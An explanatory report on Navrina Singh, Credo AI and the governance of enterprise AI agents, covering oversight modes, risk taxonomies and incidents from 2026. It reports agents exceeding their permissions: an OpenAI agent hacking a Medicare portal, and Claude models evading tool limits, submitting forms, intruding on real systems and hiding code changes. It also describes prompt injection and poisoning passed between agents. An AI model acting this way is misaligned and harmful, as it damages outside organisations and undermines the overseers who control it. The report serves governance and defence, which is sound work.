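# Navrina Singh on Governing AI Agents in the Enterprise

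## Who Navrina Singh is and how she came to the subject of AI agents

Navrina Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. AI governance is the set of policies, processes, roles and tools through which an organisation decides how its people may use AI and checks that they comply. Since late 2024 she has argued that companies need to change how they govern AI once they adopt AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools, reading data and taking actions.

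Singh grew up in India, moved to the United States at nineteen and took a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She then spent more than a decade in research and development at the wireless technology company Qualcomm, according to *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association's 2026 Luminary Award* (Kumar, 2026). She next worked at Microsoft on early uses of AI in virtual agents for corporate customers, according to *ECE alum Navrina Singh named to Time100 AI* (Crowley, 2025). She has said that when she came to machine learning, around 2011, she saw people feeding these systems data that made women invisible. This troubled her before autonomous action did, and she founded Credo AI in March 2020 with bias and trust in mind.

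The U.S. Department of Commerce also appointed her as one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President, before it first met in May 2022. Members serve three years and may serve a second term. Kumar still listed her as a member in August 2026. The committee's official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, does not list current members and, as of July 2026, showed no planned meetings, so it is hard to tell how active her role is now.

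### What Credo AI sells

Credo AI's main product is a platform that companies use to keep a register of their AI, assess the risk of each use and collect evidence that it complies with laws and standards. Credo AI's website also lists "shadow AI discovery", which looks for AI that employees use without approval. In 2025 Singh explained the core of the platform on Inside the ICE House, a podcast from the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. The platform first establishes the context in which a customer wants to use AI. Software that the company calls "policy intelligence" then turns the customer's own values, the relevant regulations and standards, and good practice in the field into a set of measures. The platform tests the customer's models, applications and data sets against those measures.

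Credo AI's customers are mostly large organisations. Crowley names Mastercard, McKinsey and Northrop Grumman as clients, and reports that the company quadrupled its revenue and doubled its customer base in the year to September 2025, but gives no starting figure for either. Singh said the company raised about $43 million in its first five years. In May 2025 it connected its product to Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for people who build AI applications. This brought governance to engineers at the design stage, whereas previously it had mainly reached risk and compliance staff later in the process.

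Singh therefore profits if companies accept her argument about agents. She is open about her commercial interest, and she usually argues that governance helps a company win. She compares it to the brakes and pit crew of a racing car, and says that firms which govern well land customers faster and keep them longer. She may be right, but she has offered no figures in her interviews to support this.

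Singh was wrong to say in *How to make AI more responsible*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, that Credo AI "created and coined the term AI governance". The term appeared in the titles of Gasser and Almeida's *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017) and Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford, before the company existed. She later said that Credo AI created the AI governance "category". That claim is about a market for software, so earlier academic papers cannot show whether it is true.

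### Her method before agents

Singh had a general method for governing AI before agents became her subject. She laid it out for the consultancy's senior partner Lareina Yee in McKinsey's *Keeping artificial intelligence real*, an interview from 11 October 2024, by the date in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast At the Edge*. It runs as follows:

1. The company lists everywhere it uses AI and keeps the list as a registry.
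2. It agrees on what "good" means for those uses, and chooses benchmarks and tests that match its values.
3. It names the people who will answer for the results.
4. It puts in tools that let every team do this in the same way.
5. It keeps measuring, and revises its earlier answers as results come in. Singh describes this step as never done.

The second step matters most. Singh holds that no single definition of good is enough, because it varies between people, companies and countries. On the Pioneers of AI podcast, she mentioned several standards a company might adopt: the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, the international standard ISO 42001, the EU's AI Act, or the company's own rules for something like facial recognition. Sometimes the law determines part of the standard. Her example was hiring, where New York City requires employers that buy automated hiring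 tools to carry out a fairness audit. Where no law applies, her method can show that a company follows its own standard, but it gives no independent way to judge whether that standard is good.

Singh governs each use of AI as well as the model itself. If a company uses one language model for marketing, search and coding, she would set different guardrails for each because the context differs. In her account, data carries little risk until somebody uses it in an application. This approach is sensible because the same model may produce a biased sentence in a draft advertisement and a biased ranking of job applicants, but the ranking can keep someone from getting a job.

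The first step of this method, the registry entry, works less well for agents. An entry for a hiring tool can describe its function fairly completely, because the tool does one thing. An entry for an agent can list its goal and permissions, as the Agent Registry that Credo AI later offered does, but the agent chooses its own steps toward that goal. A company could therefore fill in the entry correctly and still not know what the agent will do.

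### What an agent is, and where the person stands

*From Assistant to Agent* (Sherman, Shattuck and colleagues, 2025), a Credo AI white paper that Singh co-wrote, explains how agents differ from earlier chatbots. The first version of ChatGPT answered questions but could not fetch new data or run code, and its answers had no effect until a person copied them somewhere. An agent receives a goal, plans its own steps, reads from databases or the web, writes to files and other systems, runs code, and adjusts to the results, without a new prompt at each step.

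The language model inside an agent produces only text. The *harness*, ordinary software wrapped around the model, turns that text into action. Suppose a company uses an agent to chase an unpaid invoice. The model outputs an agreed marker, the name of a function (here, one that sends email) and the details to pass to it. The harness detects the marker, calls the email system and returns the response to the model as text. The model then uses that response to choose the next step.

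According to Sherman and colleagues, the harness does this conversion deterministically, so the same text always produces the same call. This matters for governance because, although nobody can fully predict what the model will write, anything it tries to do through its tools must pass through code that people can inspect and restrict. If the harness has no email function, the model's request to send an email remains text. In a July 2026 product post, Credo AI describes the harness as the software that controls which tools an agent can reach and which data it can see.

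In a multi-agent workflow, several agents carry out a task and pass work, data or instructions to one another. Commonly, an "orchestrator" agent starts "child" agents through its harness, gives each a piece of the task and reads what they return, much as a person would with a single agent. In April 2025, Sherman and colleagues could cite few software-only examples. They pointed to Waymo's self-driving cars and autonomous drones, but also counted "deep research" tools, which search the web and write reports, as a simple case.

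The white paper sorts human oversight into three modes:

- *Human in the loop*: a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Sherman and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis or financial approvals.
- *Human on the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. They think this suits medium-risk work, for example customer service chatbots.
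- *Human out of the loop*: the system acts without live supervision, and people review it only afterwards. They would keep this for well-understood tasks where errors do little harm, but concede that airport facial recognition and ad auctions already run this way, whatever their risk.

Their best example is Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, which moved along this scale within a few years. Its first AI feature was a chat window where programmers asked questions about a language or a library, then wrote the code themselves. Cursor later let the AI read the project's existing code before answering, which improved the answers, though programmers still wrote the code. The next feature, first called Composer and then Edit, changed the code files directly, but the programmer had to accept or reject each change. With the Agent feature, the programmer states a goal, and the AI works independently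 for a substantial time, editing files and running its code to check that it works, before presenting the result.

Sherman and colleagues say that Edit was arguably not yet a true agent, since it did little planning, but that it moved oversight towards "on the loop". The second claim looks wrong by their own definition, because a person who must accept every change is still in the loop. It makes more sense as a remark about behaviour. A programmer who faces forty proposed changes may click "accept" on all of them, so the approval step provides hardly any oversight in practice. The white paper warns of this complacency elsewhere.

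Sherman and colleagues class Cursor's Agent as either human-on-the-loop or human-out-of-the-loop, depending on how people use it, so two teams with the same tool can supervise it quite differently. Singh's older principle that one should govern the use and not the model still applies, but the company must now also decide how much the AI may do before a person looks. Sherman and colleagues list several risks that follow from this growing independence, including security holes, unforeseen actions and agents that alter their own instructions.

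They also expect companies in general to follow a path like Cursor's. Their forecast has five phases, starting with employees trying out tools on their own and ending with agents handling whole workflows, at which point they expect companies to cut staff. They base it on how companies adopted generative AI after 2022, but give no dates or data for the sequence. Each phase calls for more governance than the one before, which is what Credo AI sells.

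### What Singh has said about agents, and when

Agents do not come up in the McKinsey interview of October 2024, where Singh spoke of AI as a "copilot for humans". Her main statements on them came after it:

- 27 November 2024: on Pioneers of AI, Singh warned that agents would soon be representing people and pursuing their objectives, and asked listeners to imagine what could go wrong if nobody governed them or aligned them to the right values.
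- 29 April 2025: Sherman, Shattuck, Singh and Eisenberg told companies to choose a mode of oversight whenever they build an agent, because they could no longer assume that a person would approve each step.
- 19 August 2025: in The Neuron's *AI Governance Unpacked* (2025), another podcast, Singh discussed the governance of agents along with trust scores for models and the differences between EU and US regulation.
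- 14 July 2026: Singh (2026), in *The Agentic Trust Moment*, argued that governance has to apply at the moment an agent acts, and introduced Agent Governor, a Credo AI product built for that purpose.

Her position changed over these twenty months. When the host of Pioneers of AI suggested in 2024 that agents and other new systems needed a new framework, Singh answered with her existing method, which was to agree on what good looks like and then test against it. At the HumanX conference in 2026, People Managing People reported, she said that governance used to be about policy and now had to be about guardrails that operate while the system runs. By July 2026 she thought that evaluations, dashboards and review boards were still right for applications, models and vendors, but that they "just do not work for agents". The question had moved from whether a system reflects a company's values to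 what a particular agent may do at a given moment with a given tool and data. The older method is still needed, because someone has to decide what is acceptable before software can enforce it.

Some of these sources are better evidence of Singh's own views than others. The white paper has four authors, with Eli Sherman listed first and Singh third, so she put her name to its position but did not necessarily write its wording. It ends with a section on how Credo AI's platform can help. Singh alone wrote the July 2026 essay, though it also announces a new product. Credo AI's product pages are company copy, so quoting them as her views would be a mistake.

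The podcasts come closest to her unscripted speech, but their transcripts are machine-generated. The Pioneers of AI transcript carries a warning that it is not fully corrected, and anyone quoting the August 2025 episode word for word should check the transcript against the recording. McKinsey, which is a client, edited its interview with her. The two profiles, one from her old university and the other about its alumni award, are adequate sources for jobs and dates but weak evidence of how well Credo AI's product works.

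## The risks she attributes to agents, and whether they are new

In November 2024, Singh warned on Pioneers of AI about poorly aligned agents "floating around representing you". The important word is "representing", because if an agent emails a supplier on a manager's behalf, the supplier may hold the manager to the message even if she would never have written it. Singh did not explain in that interview how an agent would come to do this. Sherman and colleagues offered an explanation in their white paper five months later.

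### How agents take people out of the process

Sherman and colleagues list five differences between agents and earlier AI tools. Each one removes something a person used to do between the model's output and its effect on the world.

| Difference | Earlier tools | Agents | What a person no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Waited for a prompt | Keep working towards a goal | Ask for each step |
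| Read access | Saw only what the user supplied | Fetch data from databases, documents and the web | Choose what the model sees |
| Write access | Gave the user text | Change files and databases, send messages | Put the output to use |
| Execution | Could not run code | Run code and call other software | Decide whether to run it |
| Memory | Kept only the current session or file | Keep track of earlier steps, sometimes over the long term | Decide what to try after a failure |

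The differences matter most in combination. A chatbot that reads a misleading web page gives a bad answer, but a person reads that answer before acting on it. If an agent can both read the web and write to the company's database, a sentence that a stranger put on a web page can lead it to change a customer record without any employee seeing the sentence or the change.

Three of the five (reading, writing and running code) are also permissions that a company can grant or withhold. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge this when they say agents can write to other systems if someone has given them enough access.

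### The four risks of a single agent

The first risk is what they call unpredictable autonomy. An agent that misunderstands its goal keeps working, whereas a chatbot that misunderstands a question stops after giving a poor answer. An agent may also understand its goal but pursue it in a way its designers never expected. Giving an agent more freedom increases the number of action sequences open to it, so testers can try a smaller share of them in advance. Sherman and colleagues expect that for the foreseeable future testers will only be able to observe how an agent behaves in particular settings, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave in others. They worry that an agent could be doing something it shouldn't without anyone knowing.

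Agents also have security weaknesses. The main one is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in data that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for them. Sherman and colleagues give the example of an email or web page with a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous orders and do something else. The model may obey because it receives both its orders and its data as text. It could then leak personal data or API keys, which are the passwords that programs use with each other. More conventional weaknesses include writing code with exploitable bugs and running malicious scripts. An attacker who takes control of an agent can also use its credentials to reach other systems.

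Agents can also cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. In the white paper's examples, a marketing agent sends a private internal memo to a customer mailing list, a sales agent offers a discount it has no authority to give, and an HR agent repeats a bias in old data when it recommends whom to hire or what to pay. People make these mistakes too, but an agent works fast enough that the memo may reach every customer before anyone looks.

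The last of the four is self-modification. Some agents can change their own plans or code, or start new agents. Sherman and colleagues fear that such an agent could drift from its original limits, for example by dropping a safety check as unnecessary or starting a copy of itself with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). They concede that agents that truly rewrite their own code are still experimental.

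### Risks to the organisation

Sherman and colleagues also say that a company using an agent cannot escape liability by blaming the machine, and should treat the agent's actions as if the company or its employees had taken them. They state this as a general rule, without saying which country's law they mean. They advise companies to insure against an agent's errors and to seek contracts in which the vendor shares the liability.

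The other organisational risks concern staff. Employees may trust an agent too much, like a programmer who deploys its code without understanding it and later finds a security hole. They may also trust it too little, out of habit or suspicion, so the company loses the benefit of a system that does the job better than they do. Finally, they may lose skills. If an agent writes all the reports, for example, junior analysts never learn to write one.

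Loss of skills seems the most serious of these risks in the long run, because it makes the others harder to remedy. A company that relies on people to catch an agent's mistakes needs people who could have done the work themselves.

### The dispute over whether the risks are new

Sherman and colleagues conclude that governing agents requires a "paradigm shift", not just an extension of existing AI governance. But they also compare agents to "autonomous junior employees", whom companies have long managed. They say that the risks between agents "are not unique" if agents are seen as stand-ins for human workers, since people also collude and get around procedures. They add that some of the hard problems in governance, such as collecting the context of every use and clearing routine approvals, are more urgent with agents but not necessarily unique to them. *The Rise of AI Agents* (Sherman, 2025),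 a summary to which Singh contributed, likewise says that agents will bring the same oversight problems companies have long had with employees, and soon after warns of "fundamentally new technical risks".

Their answer to this tension is that agents work at a greater scale and speed than people, so oversight has to be faster and broader too. That is a difference of degree, but a large one can defeat a control. For example, a supervisor who reads ten outgoing letters a day cannot read ten thousand. The two claims are also easier to reconcile because the risks may well be new to AI governance, which developed around reviews of models and documents, but familiar to a security or personnel department.

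Singh was arguing that older governance methods fall short for AI before agents became her subject. On Pioneers of AI, she recalled that around 2018 and 2019 people thought they could govern AI with the methods they used for other software. She disagreed because AI was too dynamic for "static ways to govern".

Critics can reply that companies have always given work to people and programs they could not fully predict. A company gives a new clerk only the files the job requires, caps the discount a salesperson can offer without a signature, has a second person approve large payments and tests untrusted software on an isolated machine. These controls work without anyone knowing what the clerk is thinking. A sales system that rejects any discount above ten per cent will do so whether a salesperson or an agent enters it.

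McKerchar takes this view of two incidents from the summer of 2026 in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos. In one, an OpenAI test agent broke out of its isolated environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic's Claude models carried out a set of intrusions during security tests. He argues that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment, and that cybersecurity fundamentals three decades old "still decide the outcome". Sophos sells conventional security, so he, like Singh, has a commercial interest.

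The broadest survey of opinion partly supports both sides. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public about the security of AI agents, and NIST published a summary of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. According to one reply, *Agent Security RFI* from the think tank Center for a New American Security, they need adapting because ordinary software carries out predefined instructions, whereas an agent selects its own actions, so an organisation has to trust the agent's judgment as well as its execution.

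"Adaptation" describes most of this better than "paradigm shift" does. However, the consultation covered only security, and it recorded opinions, which are weaker evidence than what agents have done.

### The tests and incidents of 2026

Prompt injection is the best documented of the four risks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving office-type tools, coding and the use of a computer screen. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of data that the agent would read, such as an email. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign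 of it in the agent's final answer.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these results an upper bound because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. They do not offer the rates as a measure of how often attacks happen in practice. Still, even the lowest rate is one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily send another email. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

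Prompt injection is also the risk with the strongest claim to be new. Sherman and colleagues liken it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever the user types as data, never as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, with no built-in separation between them. A company can still limit the damage by the old method of restricting what the agent can access.

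The clearest case of unpredictable autonomy is the breach of an Australian government website, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from documents tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency in charge, that its model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, when he disclosed the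 breach in September, also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage.

Nobody had told the agent to break into anything, so the breach closely matches what Sherman and colleagues feared, including their worry that nobody would notice. OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions" of runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and staff there found the email the next day during a routine inbox check.

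McKerchar's argument fits the server well, because a human attacker could have used the same flaw and the agency could fix it in the usual way. It fits the agent less well, because a junior analyst who was refused data by one agency would probably email to ask for it. Few analysts could break into another agency's server, and those who could would know it was a crime. Companies rely on this every day without writing it into a policy, but they cannot assume it of an agent that does a junior analyst's work and has the skills of a hacker.

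The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a company that buys the public product should get a more restrained agent. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologised. It did not blame the agent, which is how Sherman and colleagues think a company should behave, though an apology does not settle who is legally liable.

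Milder behaviour of the same kind has turned up at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
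- It used URL shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

These cases matter for companies because the tasks were ordinary. A Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. It also reports that in most cases Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions spelling out the permitted actions might have prevented some of this. Managers of junior staff would give the same advice, but Anthropic also notes that vague tasks come up every day in real use.

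The sensitive form is the closest example here to the white paper's misdirected memo. It shows that agents do take wrong actions with outside effects, though the memo and the discount are hypothetical. People can restrict what passes through the harness, the software through which an agent acts, but the URL shorteners show that a restriction stops only the routes its author thought of.

The most dramatic incidents of the year are weaker evidence for Singh's argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in hacking exercises. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it by mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that in one case the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised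 a company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a similar exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

These agents had been told to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The four misconfigured tests largely support McKerchar's view, since a properly closed network would have prevented the harm. But containment was not the only problem, because Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

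Self-modification has the least support. Claude got around a limit in its own tools, which resembles the white paper's agent that ignores a safety check. Anthropic has also published case studies of agents that altered records or hid a code change, and says that models sometimes pursue a motivation of their own against the user's instructions. But an agent can disobey without first changing its instructions, so the process that Sherman and colleagues describe, in which an agent edits its own goals and gradually drifts from its limits, remains conjecture on this evidence. Under-reliance and the loss of skills also remain conjecture, because none of these incidents could test them. Over-reliance has some indirect support from the prompt-injection competition, where a successful attack usually left the user with a normal-looking answer, so an employee who read only that answer would miss the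 attack.

All of these incidents come from AI developers, except the one at the UK institute, and none comes from an ordinary company using an agent it bought, so it is hard to say how common such behaviour is in the offices Singh has in mind. Developers probably have more incidents because they run unreleased models with fewer safeguards and on unusual tasks. They also look much harder for incidents. After Anthropic found its fourth intrusion, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Few companies could carry out such a search, and according to Fortune, none of the organisations affected by the first three intrusions had noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

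## Why she says governance must cover agents working together

Singh argues that a company can approve each of its agents separately and still not govern what they do in combination. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each does what its owner approved, but the first can promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks. Testing either agent alone could easily miss the problem.

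### Three ways agents meet

In their white paper, Sherman and colleagues distinguish three cases: an orchestrator agent directs several others, a company runs several independent agents that come into contact, or the agents of two different companies deal with each other.

A company has much less power over the other agent in the last case. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by who can set the rules. Its first tier covers both of the white paper's in-house cases, because one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. The report separates dealings between companies that have agreed on common rules, like the sellers in an online marketplace, from those on the open internet, where agents meet with no shared rules. This split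 is useful because a contract gives a company some recourse if the other side's agent misbehaves.

A company can also move between these tiers without deciding to. If it builds a chatbot for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it knows nothing about.

### The seven risk factors

The white paper's list of what can go wrong comes from a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, named seven factors that can make groups of agents fail:

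- *Information asymmetries*: one agent knows something the other doesn't. Two negotiating agents may miss a deal that suits both, because neither can trust what the other says about its limits.
- *Network effects*: a small change in one agent, or in which agents are connected, can change how the whole group behaves. Errors can also build up as information passes along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. Its score fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.
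- *Selection pressures*: training and customers' choices can favour agents with bad habits. If companies keep whichever negotiating agent wins most often, they may end up with one that deceives.
- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents react to each other's reactions until the loop runs out of control. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it.
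- *Commitment and trust*: agents that cannot make believable promises miss useful deals. Agents that can make them can also make believable threats, or stick to a commitment that was a mistake.
- *Emergent agency*: a group acquires a goal or ability that none of its members has, much as ants together build bridges.
- *Multi-agent security*: attackers gain new routes, such as an instruction that each hijacked agent passes on to the next.

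Hammond and colleagues treat these as causes. They also name three kinds of failure that can result: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. Sherman and colleagues adopted the causes but not the kinds of failure, which a manager might find easier to use. The refund dispute, for example, is a conflict.

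Researchers still use the seven factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), for example, uses them and says that tests of single agents cannot predict such risks. But much of the original evidence came from small experiments, simulations and older trading software. Hammond and colleagues said that multi-agent systems were still rare, and that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of the time.

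Reid and colleagues describe a case closer to office work. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents built on models from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. One model's ordinary error wasted days of work because the agents kept confirming it for each other.

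### Poisoning and common standards

On The Neuron's podcast in August 2025, Singh talked about one company's agent "poisoning" another's. She also discussed what agents should share with each other and the need for interoperability standards, which let agents from different makers work together.

Reid and colleagues explain how such poisoning could work. A prompt injection hijacks one agent, which copies the instruction into its own messages, so the next agent follows it too, possibly at another company. Each company sees only a small oddity, such as one unexpected call to an outside service. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours. This shows that attackers are interested, but not how often they succeed.

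Sharing information is difficult because language models are poor at tracking who is allowed to know what. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which models that summarised meetings leaked private information about 40 per cent of the time, even when explicitly instructed to protect it. The test dates from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Reid and colleagues advise giving each agent only the information it is allowed to pass on, which avoids relying on the model to withhold anything.

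Some technical standards already exist. IMDA mentions the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other. But agents that share a format can still interpret the same message differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents have followed the format correctly. Companies would therefore have to agree on units, date formats and terms as well as on a protocol. Easier connections could also help a poisoned message spread, so a good standard would limit what agents can send each other.

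Singh raised this concern early. In April 2025, the white paper had said of all three cases that "most organizations likely don't face these risks yet", and its five-phase forecast puts coordination across company boundaries last. Her concern is compatible with the paper's view, since standards take years to agree on and work on them has to start before the need is urgent. But her remarks about poisoning were a forecast, and few companies would have had a reason to buy software to protect against it that year.

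### How small errors add up

Sherman and colleagues also call for "compounding error analysis", meaning ways to track how small errors in parts of a task can make the whole task fail. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the idea.

Suppose four agents work one after another, and each takes ten steps. Each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them.

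- One agent finishes without error 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent of the time.
- The whole chain finishes without error 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67 per cent of the time.
- If a check after each agent repairs 80 per cent of faulty handovers, the share of faulty handovers falls from about 9.6 to 1.9 per cent. The chain then succeeds about 0.981⁴ ≈ 93 per cent of the time.

A company that approved each agent because it was right nine times in ten would thus have a process that goes wrong one time in three. But a single agent that took forty steps would also succeed only 67 per cent of the time. The success rate drops because the work is long, and dividing the work among several agents at least creates natural places to check it.

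The assumption of independent errors makes the estimate too low if all four agents fail on the same difficult jobs and handle the rest well. In that case, the chain could succeed up to 90 per cent of the time. The assumption also makes the check look too effective. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that, when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A checker built on a similar model may therefore approve the errors it is meant to catch. If it repaired only 30 per cent of faulty handovers, the chain would succeed about 76 per cent of the time.

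Agents also seem poor at fixing each other's mistakes unprompted. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A company that can afford only one good check should probably use it on the plan.

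### What Credo AI offers

Credo AI's first product for agents was the Agent Registry, an inventory of the agents a company builds or buys. Aldana (2025) announced its public preview on 24 September in *The Era of AI Agents Has Arrived*. The registry records what each agent can do, what it may access, how independently it works and which decisions it may make. It has a library of risk scenarios, including unpredictable autonomy, cascading failures, self-modification and unauthorised access. It can send an alert when an agent behaves unexpectedly or crosses a risk threshold, and customers can choose points where a person has to step in.

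Of these scenarios, only cascading failures is mainly about how one system affects others. Aldana's example is a supply chain agent that uses outdated data and sets off a series of automated contracts with vendors. *Agents Registry*, a Credo AI product page, asks, "When one agent fails, do you know which others will break?" Answering that takes more than a list of agents, because it depends on which agents use each other's work. *Measurable Trust for Every AI System*, a Credo AI product page from 2026, advertises "dependency graphs" that map the links between agents, sub-agents, models and tools. The company also claims to combine the risks of connected systems into one score.

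In *The Hidden Risk Layer in Agentic AI*, Catania (2026) applies the same reasoning to a single agent and its tools. A security team approves three MCP connections for an agent: one reads public Slack channels, one searches the engineering department's files and one sends email. Each is acceptable alone, but together they let the agent find out who is working on a sensitive project, fetch the documents and email them to an attacker. Catania therefore proposes rating the risk of an agent and its whole set of tools together, and reassessing it whenever the set changes. Staff would spend ten minutes per agent asking what its tools could do together that nobody had authorised.

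This is good advice, and it costs little to follow. Catania says that a company can start with a spreadsheet and that Credo AI is still "building toward" this approach. He is less convincing when he says that combined capabilities are not a known category of risk. That may be true of companies' vendor reviews, but auditors have long checked that no employee can both create a supplier and approve payments to it. Companies can apply the same check to an agent's tools.

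A good map of dependencies would help most after something has gone wrong. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. With a map, staff could see which agents had used the figure and stop them, but the map would not show that the figure was false. It could also miss links that nobody had declared, such as the shared folder in the AI Village, and it would not cover anything outside the company. Correctly registering all four Village agents would not have ended their search. To prevent an action, software has to intervene as the agent attempts it, as Credo AI's Agent Governor is meant to do. The product page still listed enforcement through API gateways, which check calls between programs, as "planned".

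### Whether companies need this yet

Sceptics can reply that most corporate agents are simple enough to govern with ordinary access control, using the same narrow permissions and second approvals that companies already use for staff.

The best evidence for this view comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. They concluded that "multi‑agent coordination by design is rare". Companies had several agents but were not connecting them. In some customer service systems, one agent routed a query to another. This was usually a single handover with all the context attached, and often only one agent was active at a time. IMDA likewise says most corporate systems combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

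Neither source gives a percentage. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for the consultations, so they report what a small, well-informed group had seen. IMDA also says agentic systems commonly contain several agents, which seems to contradict Reid and colleagues. The two sources may be counting different things, since a system with a router and three specialists has several agents that hardly coordinate.

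As of 2026, some agents do interact. Coding tools already start worker agents that handle parts of a task in parallel, and different employees' assistants can interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Interaction between companies' agents is less developed. Walmart, for instance, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still negotiate through people. Singh's argument therefore applies first to software teams, and her example of one company's agent poisoning another's applies to few firms so far.

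However, access control can fail even in a simple system. For example, a scheduling agent with no access to salary data might ask the HR agent for it. The HR agent does have access, so the database lets it read the figures, and it passes them on. Security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem. The problem is older than AI, but language models are especially prone to it because they are trained to follow instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend checking, at every sensitive action, whether the person behind the original request authorised it. Companies can add this check to their existing access control.

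Using several agents can also make a company safer because, as IMDA points out, each agent can have its own narrow permissions. IMDA advises companies using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to avoid a single "all-powerful" agent and to use several with clearly defined roles.

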